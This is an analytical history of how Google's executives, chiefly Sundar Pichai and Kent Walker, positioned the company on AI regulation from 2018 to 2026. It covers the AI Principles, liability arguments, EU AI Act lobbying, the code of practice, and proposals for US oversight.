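# Google's public positions on AI regulation under Sundar Pichai and Kent Walker, 2019 to 2026

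## The 2019 white paper: government guidance and mostly self-regulation

Google is one of the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2018 its executives have told governments which AI rules they support and oppose. The most senior of them are Sundar Pichai and Kent Walker. Pichai joined the company in 2004 and became chief executive of Google in October 2015 and of its parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Walker is Alphabet's chief legal officer and president of global affairs, and has worked on its legal business for two decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief's Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026).

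Pichai and Walker's public position on AI regulation has changed considerably. In 2018 Pichai wanted companies to regulate themselves. By 2020 he was writing that AI "needs to be regulated" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *CEO Sundar Pichai Wants the Government to Regulate Google's AI Efforts*). In 2026 Walker was promoting a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), an industry-based body under a federal agency. He and Frazier discussed it on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Google first set out in detail what it wanted from governments in an unsigned white paper of January 2019.

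Google's 2019 position combined elements of four compatible approaches to regulation. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules without a legal duty to do so. Under co-regulation, industry and government share the work of writing or enforcing rules. Under sectoral regulation, the regulator already responsible for a field such as medicine, finance or aviation also makes and enforces the rules for AI in that field. Google defended this approach in a later paper by pointing out that nobody regulates mathematics or biology "horizontally", across all their uses at once. Risk-based regulation gets stricter as the possible harm grows, so a system that advises a parole board faces tougher rules than one that recommends films.

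### The 2018 AI Principles

Google's AI Principles came out of staff protests over its supply of AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition to Pichai in April 2018. Some resigned over what they called the "business of war". Google then said it would not renew the contract, and days later, in June, Pichai published the Principles.

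His post on Google's blog sets out seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other aims. Pichai then named four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
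- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything built for a purpose that breaks established principles of human rights or international law

Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The Principles were also self-regulation in the strict sense, because Pichai did not specify how Google would answer for breaking them, as CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. He defended the approach that December in a Washington Post interview, which NDTV republished. Regulating a technology in its early days is hard, he said, "but I do think companies should self-regulate". His model was genetics, where biologists had set many of the limits themselves.

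Google kept its list of excluded uses until February 2025, when it removed the promises on weapons and surveillance, as reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI* without mentioning the deleted promises. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization now had their own frameworks. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win, and wanted companies and governments to build AI that "supports national security".

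Google's *Our AI Principles* keeps two of the four exclusions in a softer form. Google still commits to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and to oversight in line with international law and human rights. Nothing replaced the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. No law had required them, so Google could drop them without anyone's consent.

### The thesis of January 2019

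Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* appeared about seven months after the Principles. It has no byline, so its positions belong to the company rather than to Pichai or Walker personally.

Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use" and would remain enough "in the vast majority of instances", within the limits that sector regulators already set. Its main argument was that existing law already applied to AI. Health regulators covered AI in healthcare, product liability and negligence law covered AI inside physical products, and human rights law offered a starting point for disputes over privacy and equality. Google gave the example of medical devices in the post that launched the paper, *Engaging policy stakeholders on issues in AI governance*, saying that the rules for them should continue to apply whether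 or not a device contains AI. Google added that any new rules had to stay flexible because the technology was young and had many uses.

Google expected existing structures to fall short only rarely. Where they did, it wanted experts in industry and academia to identify the risks and help reduce them "in consultation with civil society and government". Google wanted governments to do more internationally, though the shared norms it had in mind were again self-regulatory or co-regulatory. It thought such norms could relieve the pressure on a country to adopt a controversial use of AI just because others might, and it warned that waiting too long would produce a "global patchwork" of rules.

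The paper's historical precedents fit poorly with its case for relying mostly on self-regulation. Google reviewed five earlier technologies that had raised ethical questions, and only one, genetic engineering, was mainly self-regulated. In the 1970s, researchers meeting at Asilomar agreed to restrict their own experiments. Governments set many of the rules for the other four. They barred research on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilization, signed non-proliferation agreements for nuclear technology, banned the production of the toxic chemicals known as PCBs, and wrote a treaty for outer space. Google answered that no earlier technology matches AI in breadth and ease of access. That is true, but it also weakens the comparison with genetic engineering.

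### What Google wanted governments to clarify

Google named five areas where it wanted governments to act with civil society and AI developers. Liability was the most legally detailed of the five.

On explainability, meaning how far a company must be able to say why its system reached a result, Google asked governments to collect examples of good explanations, publish guidelines for hypothetical cases, and set minimum acceptable standards for each sector. It suggested a scale of explanation levels as one way to begin. A restaurant's table-allocation system would sit near the bottom because an unhappy diner can go elsewhere, while a system used in parole hearings would sit near the top because a prisoner has little choice and would find the decision harder to contest. Google wanted the standards to go no further than necessary. It warned that full explanations of complex systems are seldom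 affordable at scale, and that demanding them could block life-saving tools. Where a good explanation isn't feasible, it proposed other checks, such as adversarial testing, audits, and a way for people to contest the outcome.

Definitions of fairness conflict. If two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates, a lender can give loans to both at the same rate or in proportion to each group's repayment rate, and either policy is unfair by some definition. Google asked governments to say how they would rank such considerations in common hypothetical cases, and to be open about the trade-offs they make in their own welfare and criminal justice systems. It thought it was too early to prescribe metrics. It also pointed out that a company may need to infer people's race to check a system for racial bias, which existing privacy or discrimination law can make difficult.

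The safety proposals come closest to a regulatory scheme. Governments, companies and researchers would first agree on workflows and documents that show due diligence for a given use, much as airlines document maintenance. Governments and industry would then create safety marks modelled on the CE mark on electrical products in Europe. For example, a smart lock that recognises faces or fingerprints would have to beat a preset accuracy standard on a representative dataset. In most sectors, companies would assess themselves. Existing sector regulators could demand the paperwork and run independent checks later if concerns arose. The process would be stricter from the start only in special cases such as medical devices. How well this form of co-regulation protects people depends on whether regulators have the staff and skill to run checks, which Google did not discuss.

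On human-AI collaboration, Google suggested that governments identify "red-line areas" where a person must be involved. It proposed judgments of criminality and certain life-altering medical decisions. It held that a court should never delegate the verdict or the punishment to an AI system, even one shown to reduce bias. But it was sceptical of human review as a general safeguard. Reviewers can't check everything, so they usually see only the cases where the system is unsure, and they miss the errors it makes with confidence. People who work with a system that is rarely wrong also stop questioning it. Because a rule that only requires a "human in the loop" may therefore add little safety, Google asked for guidance on what meaningful involvement looks like.

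### The liability argument

Google started from the principle that a person or organization must always answer for what an AI system does. It rejected legal personhood for AI, partly because bad actors could use that status to shield themselves. It thought existing contract, tort, consumer protection and criminal law could handle most cases, as it already does in complicated supply chains like car manufacturing. But Google conceded that when many firms contribute to a system that acts with some autonomy, an injured user may struggle to show who was to blame.

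The European Commission was then reviewing its liability rules with this problem in mind. One idea was to count stand-alone software and services as "products", which would bring AI systems under strict liability, meaning the injured person would not have to prove that the defendant was at fault. Another was joint liability, which lets a claimant collect full damages from any one of several defendants, whatever its share of the fault.

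Google opposed both as general rules. It argued that strict liability could make anyone involved in making an AI system pay for problems they didn't know about and couldn't influence, even if the system had only passed on someone else's error. This risk, it said, would discourage innovation and competition. Google also criticized the broader idea of liability for "defective information", comparing it to blaming a navigation app for not knowing that a road had flooded.

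The navigation example is good, but it applies much more to defective information than to strict liability for products. As Google explains in an endnote, a claimant under the EU's product liability directive must still prove a defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. That gives some protection to a maker whose system did not cause the harm.

Google argued that under joint liability, claimants would go after the biggest company in the chain, smaller firms would have less reason to behave responsibly, and AI systems might become less safe overall. This could happen, but Google gave no evidence of how large the effect would be, and Google itself would often be the biggest company. Many legal systems also let a defendant who has paid in full recover a share from the others, which would restore some of the pressure on small firms.

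Google recommended that governments leave general liability law alone until thorough research shows that it has failed. If users face increased risk in a particular field, such as healthcare, finance or road traffic, lawmakers should close the legal gap in that field only. Where liability might deter useful innovation, they should consider safe harbors, which protect a company that meets set conditions, or caps on damages like those for medical malpractice and nuclear plants. Google suggested that compulsory insurance might be better where determining who is liable costs a lot and individual liability deters little. Under any regime, it said, a company should escape liability if it can show that it did not proximately cause a reasonably foreseeable harm.

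Google argued that if Europe wanted strict liability for AI systems that determine medical treatment, the simplest way would be to update the medical device rules. Physical devices already faced strict liability, so nothing would change for them, and Europe had precedent for treating software as a medical device. The update would cover the systems lawmakers were worried about without changing product liability for every other kind of software. Google could therefore accept strict liability in a narrow field, at least hypothetically, though it objected to applying it generally.

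The German Marshall Fund's *AI Tool Builders and Their Users*, published in February 2019, was the sharpest reply. The think tank objected that Google seemed to want less legal responsibility for its own products. It argued that early limits on liability in software licensing had led to "radical underinvestment in security", and that large companies invested seriously only after major vulnerabilities were discovered. It also argued that legislatures had protected internet platforms in the 1990s for reasons particular to that time, above all the fear that platforms would otherwise suppress their users' speech. The corresponding fear for AI is that toolmakers would block uses that nobody can verify as safe, which the think tank suggested might be a good thing. The historical argument is strong against liability caps and safe harbors, but weaker against the medical device example, where Google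 left room for stricter liability.

### Guidance or law?

Google made one large exception to its thesis. It wrote that leaving the standards for some contentious uses of AI to companies would be wrong because it would be "undemocratic", not because companies are untrustworthy. These uses bring a major and irrevocable shift in the scale of possible harm, and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. Google's examples were a new kind of weapon, and applications that end people's ability to be anonymous in a crowd or to trust what they see. Experts could advise and companies could decline to take part, but the decision "rests with government".

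This concession covers much of what the 2018 Principles had excluded. By Google's own reasoning, its promises on weapons and surveillance were never an adequate substitute for public rules, and its removal of those promises in 2025 shows why. But Google proposed no such rules in the paper. It said only that it would share its developing views on contentious uses "in the near future".

Critics at the time mostly made a broader complaint, which the headline of ETCentric's *Google's AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws* (2019) sums up. Sandra Wachter, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted "hard laws" on explanations rather than a code of conduct because she considered explanations a human rights issue. She called the five areas "a good initial list" but saw a gap in "how to govern those things", as quoted in Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position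 on government involvement in AI*. Charina Chou, a Google policy lead who co-wrote the paper, answered that it was not yet "super obvious what things should be regulated and what shouldn't".

The paper's wording mostly supports the critics. Its summary contains twelve suggested actions for governments, with verbs like "assemble", "clarify", "assess" and "explore", and none is a plain request for a new legal duty on AI developers. The most specific legal instruments among them, safe harbors and liability caps, would reduce companies' liability. But "Not Laws" is an overstatement, because minimum explanation standards and red lines for human involvement could both become binding, depending on what a government did with them, and the safety marks would depend on regulators with the power to investigate. Google also acknowledged that any requirements on AI providers and their clients would need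 backing from "new norms, standards, regulations, or laws" to work consistently.

The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, gave two counterexamples to the claim that existing law was coping. Many American courts were still using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, after journalists had found racial bias in it. Face recognition systems on the market were far less accurate for women and people with darker skin. The think tank admitted that COMPAS used hard-coded rules rather than machine learning, but argued that if the law could not control a simple system, it was unlikely to control a complex one. Still, it agreed with Google that a stand-alone field of AI regulation would be a mistake. It wanted existing regulators to have more technical expertise, better tools for testing AI, and enough legal authority to compel responsible behaviour.

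Google's rivals had gone further on face recognition. Microsoft had called for federal legislation that would include a conspicuous notice to people when the technology is in use, and Amazon said it was "very interested" in working on guidance or legislation. Google said it had chosen not to sell a general-purpose face recognition service, partly for fear that customers would use it for extreme surveillance. That decision may well have prevented more harm in 2019 than a rival's call for a law, but it bound nobody else and Google could reverse it at will.

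In late March 2019, Google tried self-regulation again by appointing a board of outside advisers to help guide its use of AI. The board caused bitter disagreement inside the company, and Google backed down little more than a week later, HeraldNet reported.

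## Pichai's 2020 call for regulation and Google's response to the EU AI Act

Nine months after the advisory board collapsed, Pichai (2020) called for government regulation in *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, a Financial Times op-ed dated 19 January. He wrote that there was "no question in my mind" that AI "needs to be regulated". A little over a year earlier, he had said that companies should regulate themselves.

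The European Commission, which drafts EU law, was then about to publish its plans for AI. *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’* (Drozdiak, 2020) reported that under an early draft, companies developing AI for risky fields such as medicine and transport could face binding new duties. Pichai gave a speech in Brussels on 20 January and was due to meet Margrethe Vestager, who oversaw the EU's digital policy and, as competition chief, had fined Google more than €8 billion. Europe was probably going to regulate AI whatever he wrote, but the content of the rules was still undecided.

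### What the op-ed asked for

Pichai began by noting that the combustion engine let people travel further but caused more accidents, and that the internet connected people but made misinformation easier to spread. He wrote that AI has dangers too, including deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) and "nefarious uses of facial recognition", and that no company or industry can solve such problems alone. He argued that companies therefore cannot just build the technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used".

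Pichai argued that companies should adopt principles and rigorous reviews, as Google had in 2018, and that government regulation would "also play an important role". He said lawmakers could build on existing rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. He also considered existing frameworks good starting points for medical devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, but said newer areas such as self-driving cars needed new rules. He wanted international alignment, and he wanted regulators to weigh potential harms against social opportunities. He concluded that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so".

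Pichai's op-ed changed Google's position on whether to regulate AI much more than its position on how to do it. In its 2019 white paper, Google had already put existing law first and preferred sector-by-sector rules.

Some commentators suspected that Pichai was inviting weak rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) described a trend of Silicon Valley executives welcoming regulation as long as it came "on their terms". It noted complaints that the op-ed gave few specifics, and that companies have a financial motive to hold rivals to the ethical guidelines they follow themselves. TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) called the op-ed a "preemptive strike" and argued that Pichai wanted governments to regulate his competitors' AI and leave Google's alone.

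The complaint about specifics is right, since Pichai named no penalty, regulator or deadline, and the considerations he listed for a good framework (safety, explainability, fairness and accountability) would fit almost any law. TNW's claim about competitors is weaker. Rules on facial recognition would have affected Google little, since it had chosen not to sell a general-purpose version. But the one field where Pichai explicitly asked for new rules was self-driving cars, and Alphabet owned the self-driving car company Waymo. Clear rules could also help Waymo get its cars onto more roads, though. The GDPR isn't a weak model either, since it applies across all sectors and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Much therefore depended on what Google meant by a "proportionate approach", which it explained over the following months.

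### Google's detailed recommendations

The Commission published a white paper in February 2020, and Google responded on 28 May with a 45-page submission. Google argued that many existing laws were already broad enough to cover AI, and that any gaps should be filled with "practical, principles-based rules" that built on those laws (Insurance Journal, *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones*, 2020). Rappler reported that Google also considered the EU's definition of AI too broad.

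In its blog post about the submission, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, Google praised the Commission's risk-based approach but asked for a more nuanced definition of "high-risk" applications. It also had doubts about a new pre-release assessment for AI systems. Google wanted existing review processes, such as those in medicine, to expand to cover AI. For the "(probably) rare" cases that no existing regulation covered, it again wanted companies to assess themselves under government guidance, with possible scrutiny after launch.

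Google generalized these views for governments everywhere in two unsigned papers. *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) is a short statement of principles, and *Recommendations for Regulating AI* is a longer practical guide. In the guide, Google wrote that self-regulation is "vital" but "not enough", which went clearly further than the 2019 white paper.

One of Google's main principles was parity, which meant holding AI and non-AI systems to the same expectations. Google argued that regulators should compare an AI system with the process it would replace, because requiring perfection could keep out a system that does the job better than people do now. The standard could be lower in an emergency, for example when there are too few staff to screen patients. It could be higher where plenty of qualified people want the work, or where a system does much worse than existing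 methods for some groups. Google applied the same reasoning to explanations of AI decisions, since people often can't accurately explain their own. Parity is a sensible starting point for a single decision, but it works less well for a system that makes millions of them, because the same flaw can affect them all, while different people make different errors.

In its strongest request for a new duty, Google suggested that governments could require organizations that develop or use AI to commission periodic audits from independent, professionally qualified auditors. The auditors would examine whether the organization had set suitable goals for the system, had the management structures to meet them, and had procedures for finding and fixing problems. This is close to a procedural audit, which checks that a company followed its own published safety process rather than that its model is safe.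 Google's version was a little broader because auditors could also judge whether the company's goals were appropriate. Google focused on process because developers "can’t guarantee outcomes" but can follow good practice, though this means an auditor could approve the process behind a harmful system.

Google remained cautious about requiring human oversight and added practical objections to those in its white paper. It argued that human review can slow a system down, expose sensitive data to more people, and make results worse if the reviewer is biased or lacks expertise. In the extreme case, review could delay an automatic safety override. Google accepted review for uses where time is not critical, such as medical diagnosis, provided the reviewers are thoroughly trained.

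Google also wanted the organization deploying an AI system to carry out the risk assessment and make any disclosures, because only that organization knows how it will use the system. It compared the supplier of a multi-purpose AI component to a brickmaker, who can't predict everything people will build with the bricks. It thought the supplier's only legal duty on disclosure should be to avoid contract terms that stop a customer from complying. This position soon put Google at odds with European lawmakers.

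### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. An EU legislative briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, described it as the first attempt anywhere at "horizontal" regulation of AI, the all-sector approach that Google had advised against. But the draft was also risk-based, as Google had wanted, with four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the law bans the use, as with social scoring.
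- **High risk:** the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Examples are AI for hiring, education and law enforcement.
- **Limited risk:** people must be told about the AI, as with chatbots and deepfakes.
- **Minimal risk:** the law adds no binding duties for uses such as spam filters and video games.

These tiers depend on a system's purpose, so they are hard to apply to a model that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act eventually called this a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's draft left such systems out. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of EU governments, proposed requiring their providers to carry out conformity assessments too, under lighter rules than those for high-risk systems.

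Google lobbied against this, and Camille Schyns documented much of the effort in Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so its conclusions are partisan, but it obtained official records that quote Google. Schyns found that Google had told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". In a paper of July 2022, the company argued that general-purpose systems could hardly comply with the Act's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency. It called these systems "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", in a passage quoted in Perrigo's *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (2023).

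Google made a similar case in public. Marian Croak, a Google vice president, told a Politico conference in April 2022 that "the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" needed to be clearer. Google sponsored the session, and one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act took part. Pichai told Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to the minutes, that transatlantic relations on responsible AI had become even more important since Russia's aggression against Ukraine.

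Google also had more recorded meetings about AI with members of the European Parliament than any other organization. Schyns counted 28 by January 2023, compared with 18 for the European consumer organization BEUC and 14 for Microsoft. Most members didn't have to report their meetings, so the true totals were probably higher. The count is good evidence of access, but it doesn't measure how much any meeting changed the law.

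Google's argument has some force, because a developer can't know every use of its model. One customer might use it to write poems and another to rank job applicants. Critics replied that only the developer knows how it trained the model and can change it, so a law aimed at deployers would burden small companies with problems they can't fix. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that even the people who create these models don't know everything they can and can't do. That supports Google's point that uses are unpredictable, but it also makes it less plausible that a deployer could assess the model alone. The brickmaker comparison has the same weakness, because a brickmaker doesn't answer for every building but does have to supply bricks that bear the stated load.

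According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council's position of late 2022 applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but postponed the difficult parts and left them to the Commission. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which made it much harder for lawmakers to put off deciding how to regulate these systems.

### Walker and the final negotiations

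In May 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for digital policy, asked Pichai to help set up a voluntary "AI pact" before the Act took effect. Breton said afterwards that Pichai had committed to complying with all EU rules (MLex, *Google asked to help with ‘AI pact’ by EU digital chief*, 2023). The promise was easy to make, because any company operating in the EU must follow its laws and the hardest rules for Google were still under negotiation.

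Walker spoke in Brussels in November 2023, about a week before negotiators hoped to reach a deal on the AI Act. *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (Walker, 2023) called for "the best AI regulations, not the first AI regulations". Walker wanted governments to hold companies responsible when they violate public trust but not to micromanage progress, and he asked for frameworks that had "passed competitiveness checks". He also repeated Google's request for proportionate, risk-based rules that build on existing ones.

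One of the biggest disputes in the negotiations was over foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT (Foo, 2023, *AI legal framework needs to promote innovation, senior Google executive says*). The trade group DigitalEurope and 32 national associations had just warned against over-regulating them. In the published version of his speech, Walker didn't mention foundation models, and he listed the AI Act among encouraging government efforts.

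His public criticism was therefore much milder than what Google had told the Commission privately. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* accused the technology companies of asking for regulation in public while resisting "any form of regulation of foundation models" in private. In its published recommendations, however, Google accepted that suppliers could give customers general information about how they built a system and guidance on its limits, so the accusation is too strong as a description of those recommendations.

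*Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) announced that negotiators had reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a final round of 37 hours. The final Act set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models rather than classifying the models as high-risk in themselves. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

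Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability. A developer can estimate training computation in advance, but a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

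Google won on classification, since the full high-risk regime doesn't automatically apply to its models, but lost on the broader question of responsibility, since developers now have legal duties of their own, whatever their customers do. The training summary is also a mild form of the compulsory disclosure of training datasets that Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* had urged governments to be cautious about, citing copyright, privacy and contracts with customers.

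### The code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the EU had a group of independent experts write a more detailed code of practice. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest must still comply and show it in another way.

Google was at first reluctant to sign the code. In early 2025 it "cast doubt on its participation", and Meta's chief lobbyist said Meta would not sign without significant changes to the draft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The EU published the final code in July, weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August.

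On 30 July Walker announced that Google would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. He hoped that the code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools", but warned that both the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. China Daily (2025) reported that he was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Google still considered the final text better than the earlier drafts, according to its statement in Engadget's *Google will sign EU's AI Code of Practice*.

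Meta still refused to sign the EU's code for powerful AI models, citing legal uncertainty for developers. Signing put Google on the more cooperative side of the industry, but it gave up little because the underlying duties were already law. Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) reported that the Commission was also under pressure from the industry and the US government to delay enforcement.

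### Simplification and delay

Google's criticism of EU regulation became sharper that autumn. In a speech at a Politico summit in Brussels, Walker said a "complex and costly regulatory environment" was holding European companies back. He wanted lawmakers to fill gaps instead of writing sweeping rules. He also wanted them to "oversee outputs, not inputs", meaning they should manage the consequences of AI rather than the science behind it.

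That principle is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose 10^25 threshold and training summary both concern inputs. It is also somewhat at odds with Google's own support for process audits, which examine how a company works rather than what its system produces. Some rules about inputs and process have a practical justification, because a regulator that looks only at outputs may not find a serious problem until it has done harm.

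Walker supported his argument by saying that up to 83% of Chinese companies already used generative AI, while the Commission put European adoption at around 14%. Even if the gap is real, the AI Act can't have caused much of it, because its high-risk duties had not taken effect when he spoke and its duties on general-purpose models had applied for only weeks.

The Commission was then preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Walker called it an encouraging step, provided it included "meaningful simplifications" and took account of "all sizes of business". The second condition matters to Google because EU lawmakers often reserve relief for smaller companies. He did not ask the EU to delay the Act in that speech. In November Debbie Weinstein, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also criticized restrictive EU regulation, according to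 BetaNews' *Google calls on European governments to update tech regulations to embrace AI*.

The Commission published its Omnibus proposal that month, which included both simplification and delay. In January 2026, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the package was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies. They claimed in an analysis, summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the Commission had adopted key parts of the companies' message. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. But the Commission also had its own reasons to cut regulation, above all its worry about European competitiveness, and similar wording doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause.

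Google had already got the outcome it wanted on liability. In its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, it told the Commission that Europe's existing liability framework "remains fit for purpose" and that there was no real-world evidence of the problems that reform was meant to solve. The Commission nevertheless proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation for harm, then abandoned it in 2025.

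The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's proposed delay would mainly affect the high-risk duties, most of which the original Act set to start in August 2026. The proposal would move the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

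## Walker's 2023 policy agenda and Google's record on US proposals

While EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Google published *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a broader list of requests to governments everywhere. The paper is unsigned, but Walker introduced it on 19 May 2023 in a blog post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). He repeated the company's slogan that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate ...".

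Pichai was making the general case for regulation that month. He called AI the "most profound technology humanity is working on", and Fortune (2023) grouped him with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among technology leaders who wanted governments to do more. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought early government rules were always too restrictive and instead preferred an agreement among the main companies, which is close to what Pichai had wanted in 2018.

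### Opportunity, responsibility and security

The agenda has three parts, and Google wanted governments to advance all three together. The part on opportunity is mostly about public spending and skills: more research funding, shared computing power for academics and small companies, retraining for displaced workers, and easier visas for AI specialists. It also includes legal requests that would help Google directly. Google wanted privacy law to allow for the "incidental use" of personal data from the open web in training models, and copyright law to protect fair use. It also asked for a safe harbor in competition law so rival companies could work together on safety research.

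The part on responsibility contains the firmest requests for regulation. For high-risk systems, Google wanted governments to require:

- documentation of the system's intended uses, known inappropriate uses and known risks, with advice for deployers on managing them
- a risk assessment by independent experts, who could be internal or external
- disclosure of the results, with protection for trade secrets
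- practices in line with industry standards as those develop
- proportionate penalties for deployments that break the rules, with a reasonable chance to correct faults first

These are plain requests for new legal duties, and Google's 2019 white paper contained no such requests. The documentation rule also went beyond Google's 2020 position, which left nearly all disclosure to deployers.

These duties depend on the definition of "high-risk", which Google limited to systems "intended for use in applications" where serious injury or damage is a real possibility, or where people could lose access to essential services. A company that releases a chatbot for general use doesn't intend any particular high-risk application, so it could avoid these duties even if a customer later used the chatbot to screen benefit claims. Google was seeking much the same result in Brussels. The expert assessment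 is also weaker than it sounds, because a company could use its own staff if they were independent enough, and Google did not say how independent they had to be.

A chance to correct faults makes sense when a document is missing or a test is incomplete, but less so once a system has hurt someone. Google did not distinguish between the two cases.

Google also wanted governments to make existing agencies explain in detail how their powers apply to AI. The agencies would also report regularly on gaps in capacity that make it hard for companies to comply or for regulators to supervise them. The 2019 white paper had not addressed regulators' capacity.

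On security, Google proposed "next-generation" trade controls on specific applications of AI software that governments consider security risks, and on specific organizations whose support for AI research could threaten global security. It named no countries or products. Google also suggested that governments consider thresholds of size or capability above which AI systems "may present novel risks that require additional oversight". The suggestion was tentative, but it is notable because it concerns the model itself rather than its use.

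Google rejected calls for a halt. In March 2023 an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Google thought such calls were "unlikely to be successful or effective", and that a country that heeded them could miss AI's benefits and fall behind. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a halt that several governments agree on and enforce together. Google itself argued elsewhere in the same paper that democracies have an advantage because they can cooperate.

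### One AI agency or many?

The agenda left open who should regulate AI. Google addressed that question in a June 2023 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. The agency had asked in April for comments on how to make AI accountable and received more than 1,400.

Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's proposal for a "hub-and-spoke approach". A central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, would advise sector regulators, who would oversee how companies use AI in their fields. Google preferred this to a "Department of AI" because it thought a new agency would write general rules that could not adapt to such different fields.

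Google accepted that audits, assessments and certification could give some assurance that a system is trustworthy. But it warned, according to Search Engine Journal, that checks would be difficult to carry out because so many things affect a system's risks, and it wanted the checks to focus on the main risk factors.

The leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more centralized regulation than Google did. Altman told the US Senate in May that a new agency should license advanced AI, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported a new agency. OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict their deployment. A licensing agency could stop a developer before anyone had used its model, whereas under Google's plan a regulator would usually get involved only when someone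 used the model in the field it oversaw.

Walker was more flexible than Google had been in its filing. He told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but wanted the government to look at the technology "more holistically". He preferred existing agencies mainly because AI would affect many sectors and, as PYMNTS quoted him, "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances" of each.

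Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, partly agreed with Google, even though she wanted AI systems to pass some kind of certification before deployment, which is stricter than anything in Google's filing. She thought the process should depend on what a system is for and that existing agencies should keep their jurisdiction. Opponents of licensing also feared that it would protect established companies and burden open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change.

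The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* correctly objected that NIST has no power to enforce rules, but enforcement was supposed to come from the sector regulators. The bigger problem is that some dangers belong to no sector. If a chatbot helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, neither the banking regulator nor the drug regulator is obviously responsible. Google's filing was strongest on ordinary uses of AI and weakest on the risks that worried OpenAI. In 2026, Google proposed a separate body for frontier models.

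Walker's next major statement, *An opportunity agenda for AI* (Walker, 2023), was mainly about infrastructure, training and adoption. Its one addition to the hub-and-spoke plan was a central pool of experts who could advise agencies across the government.

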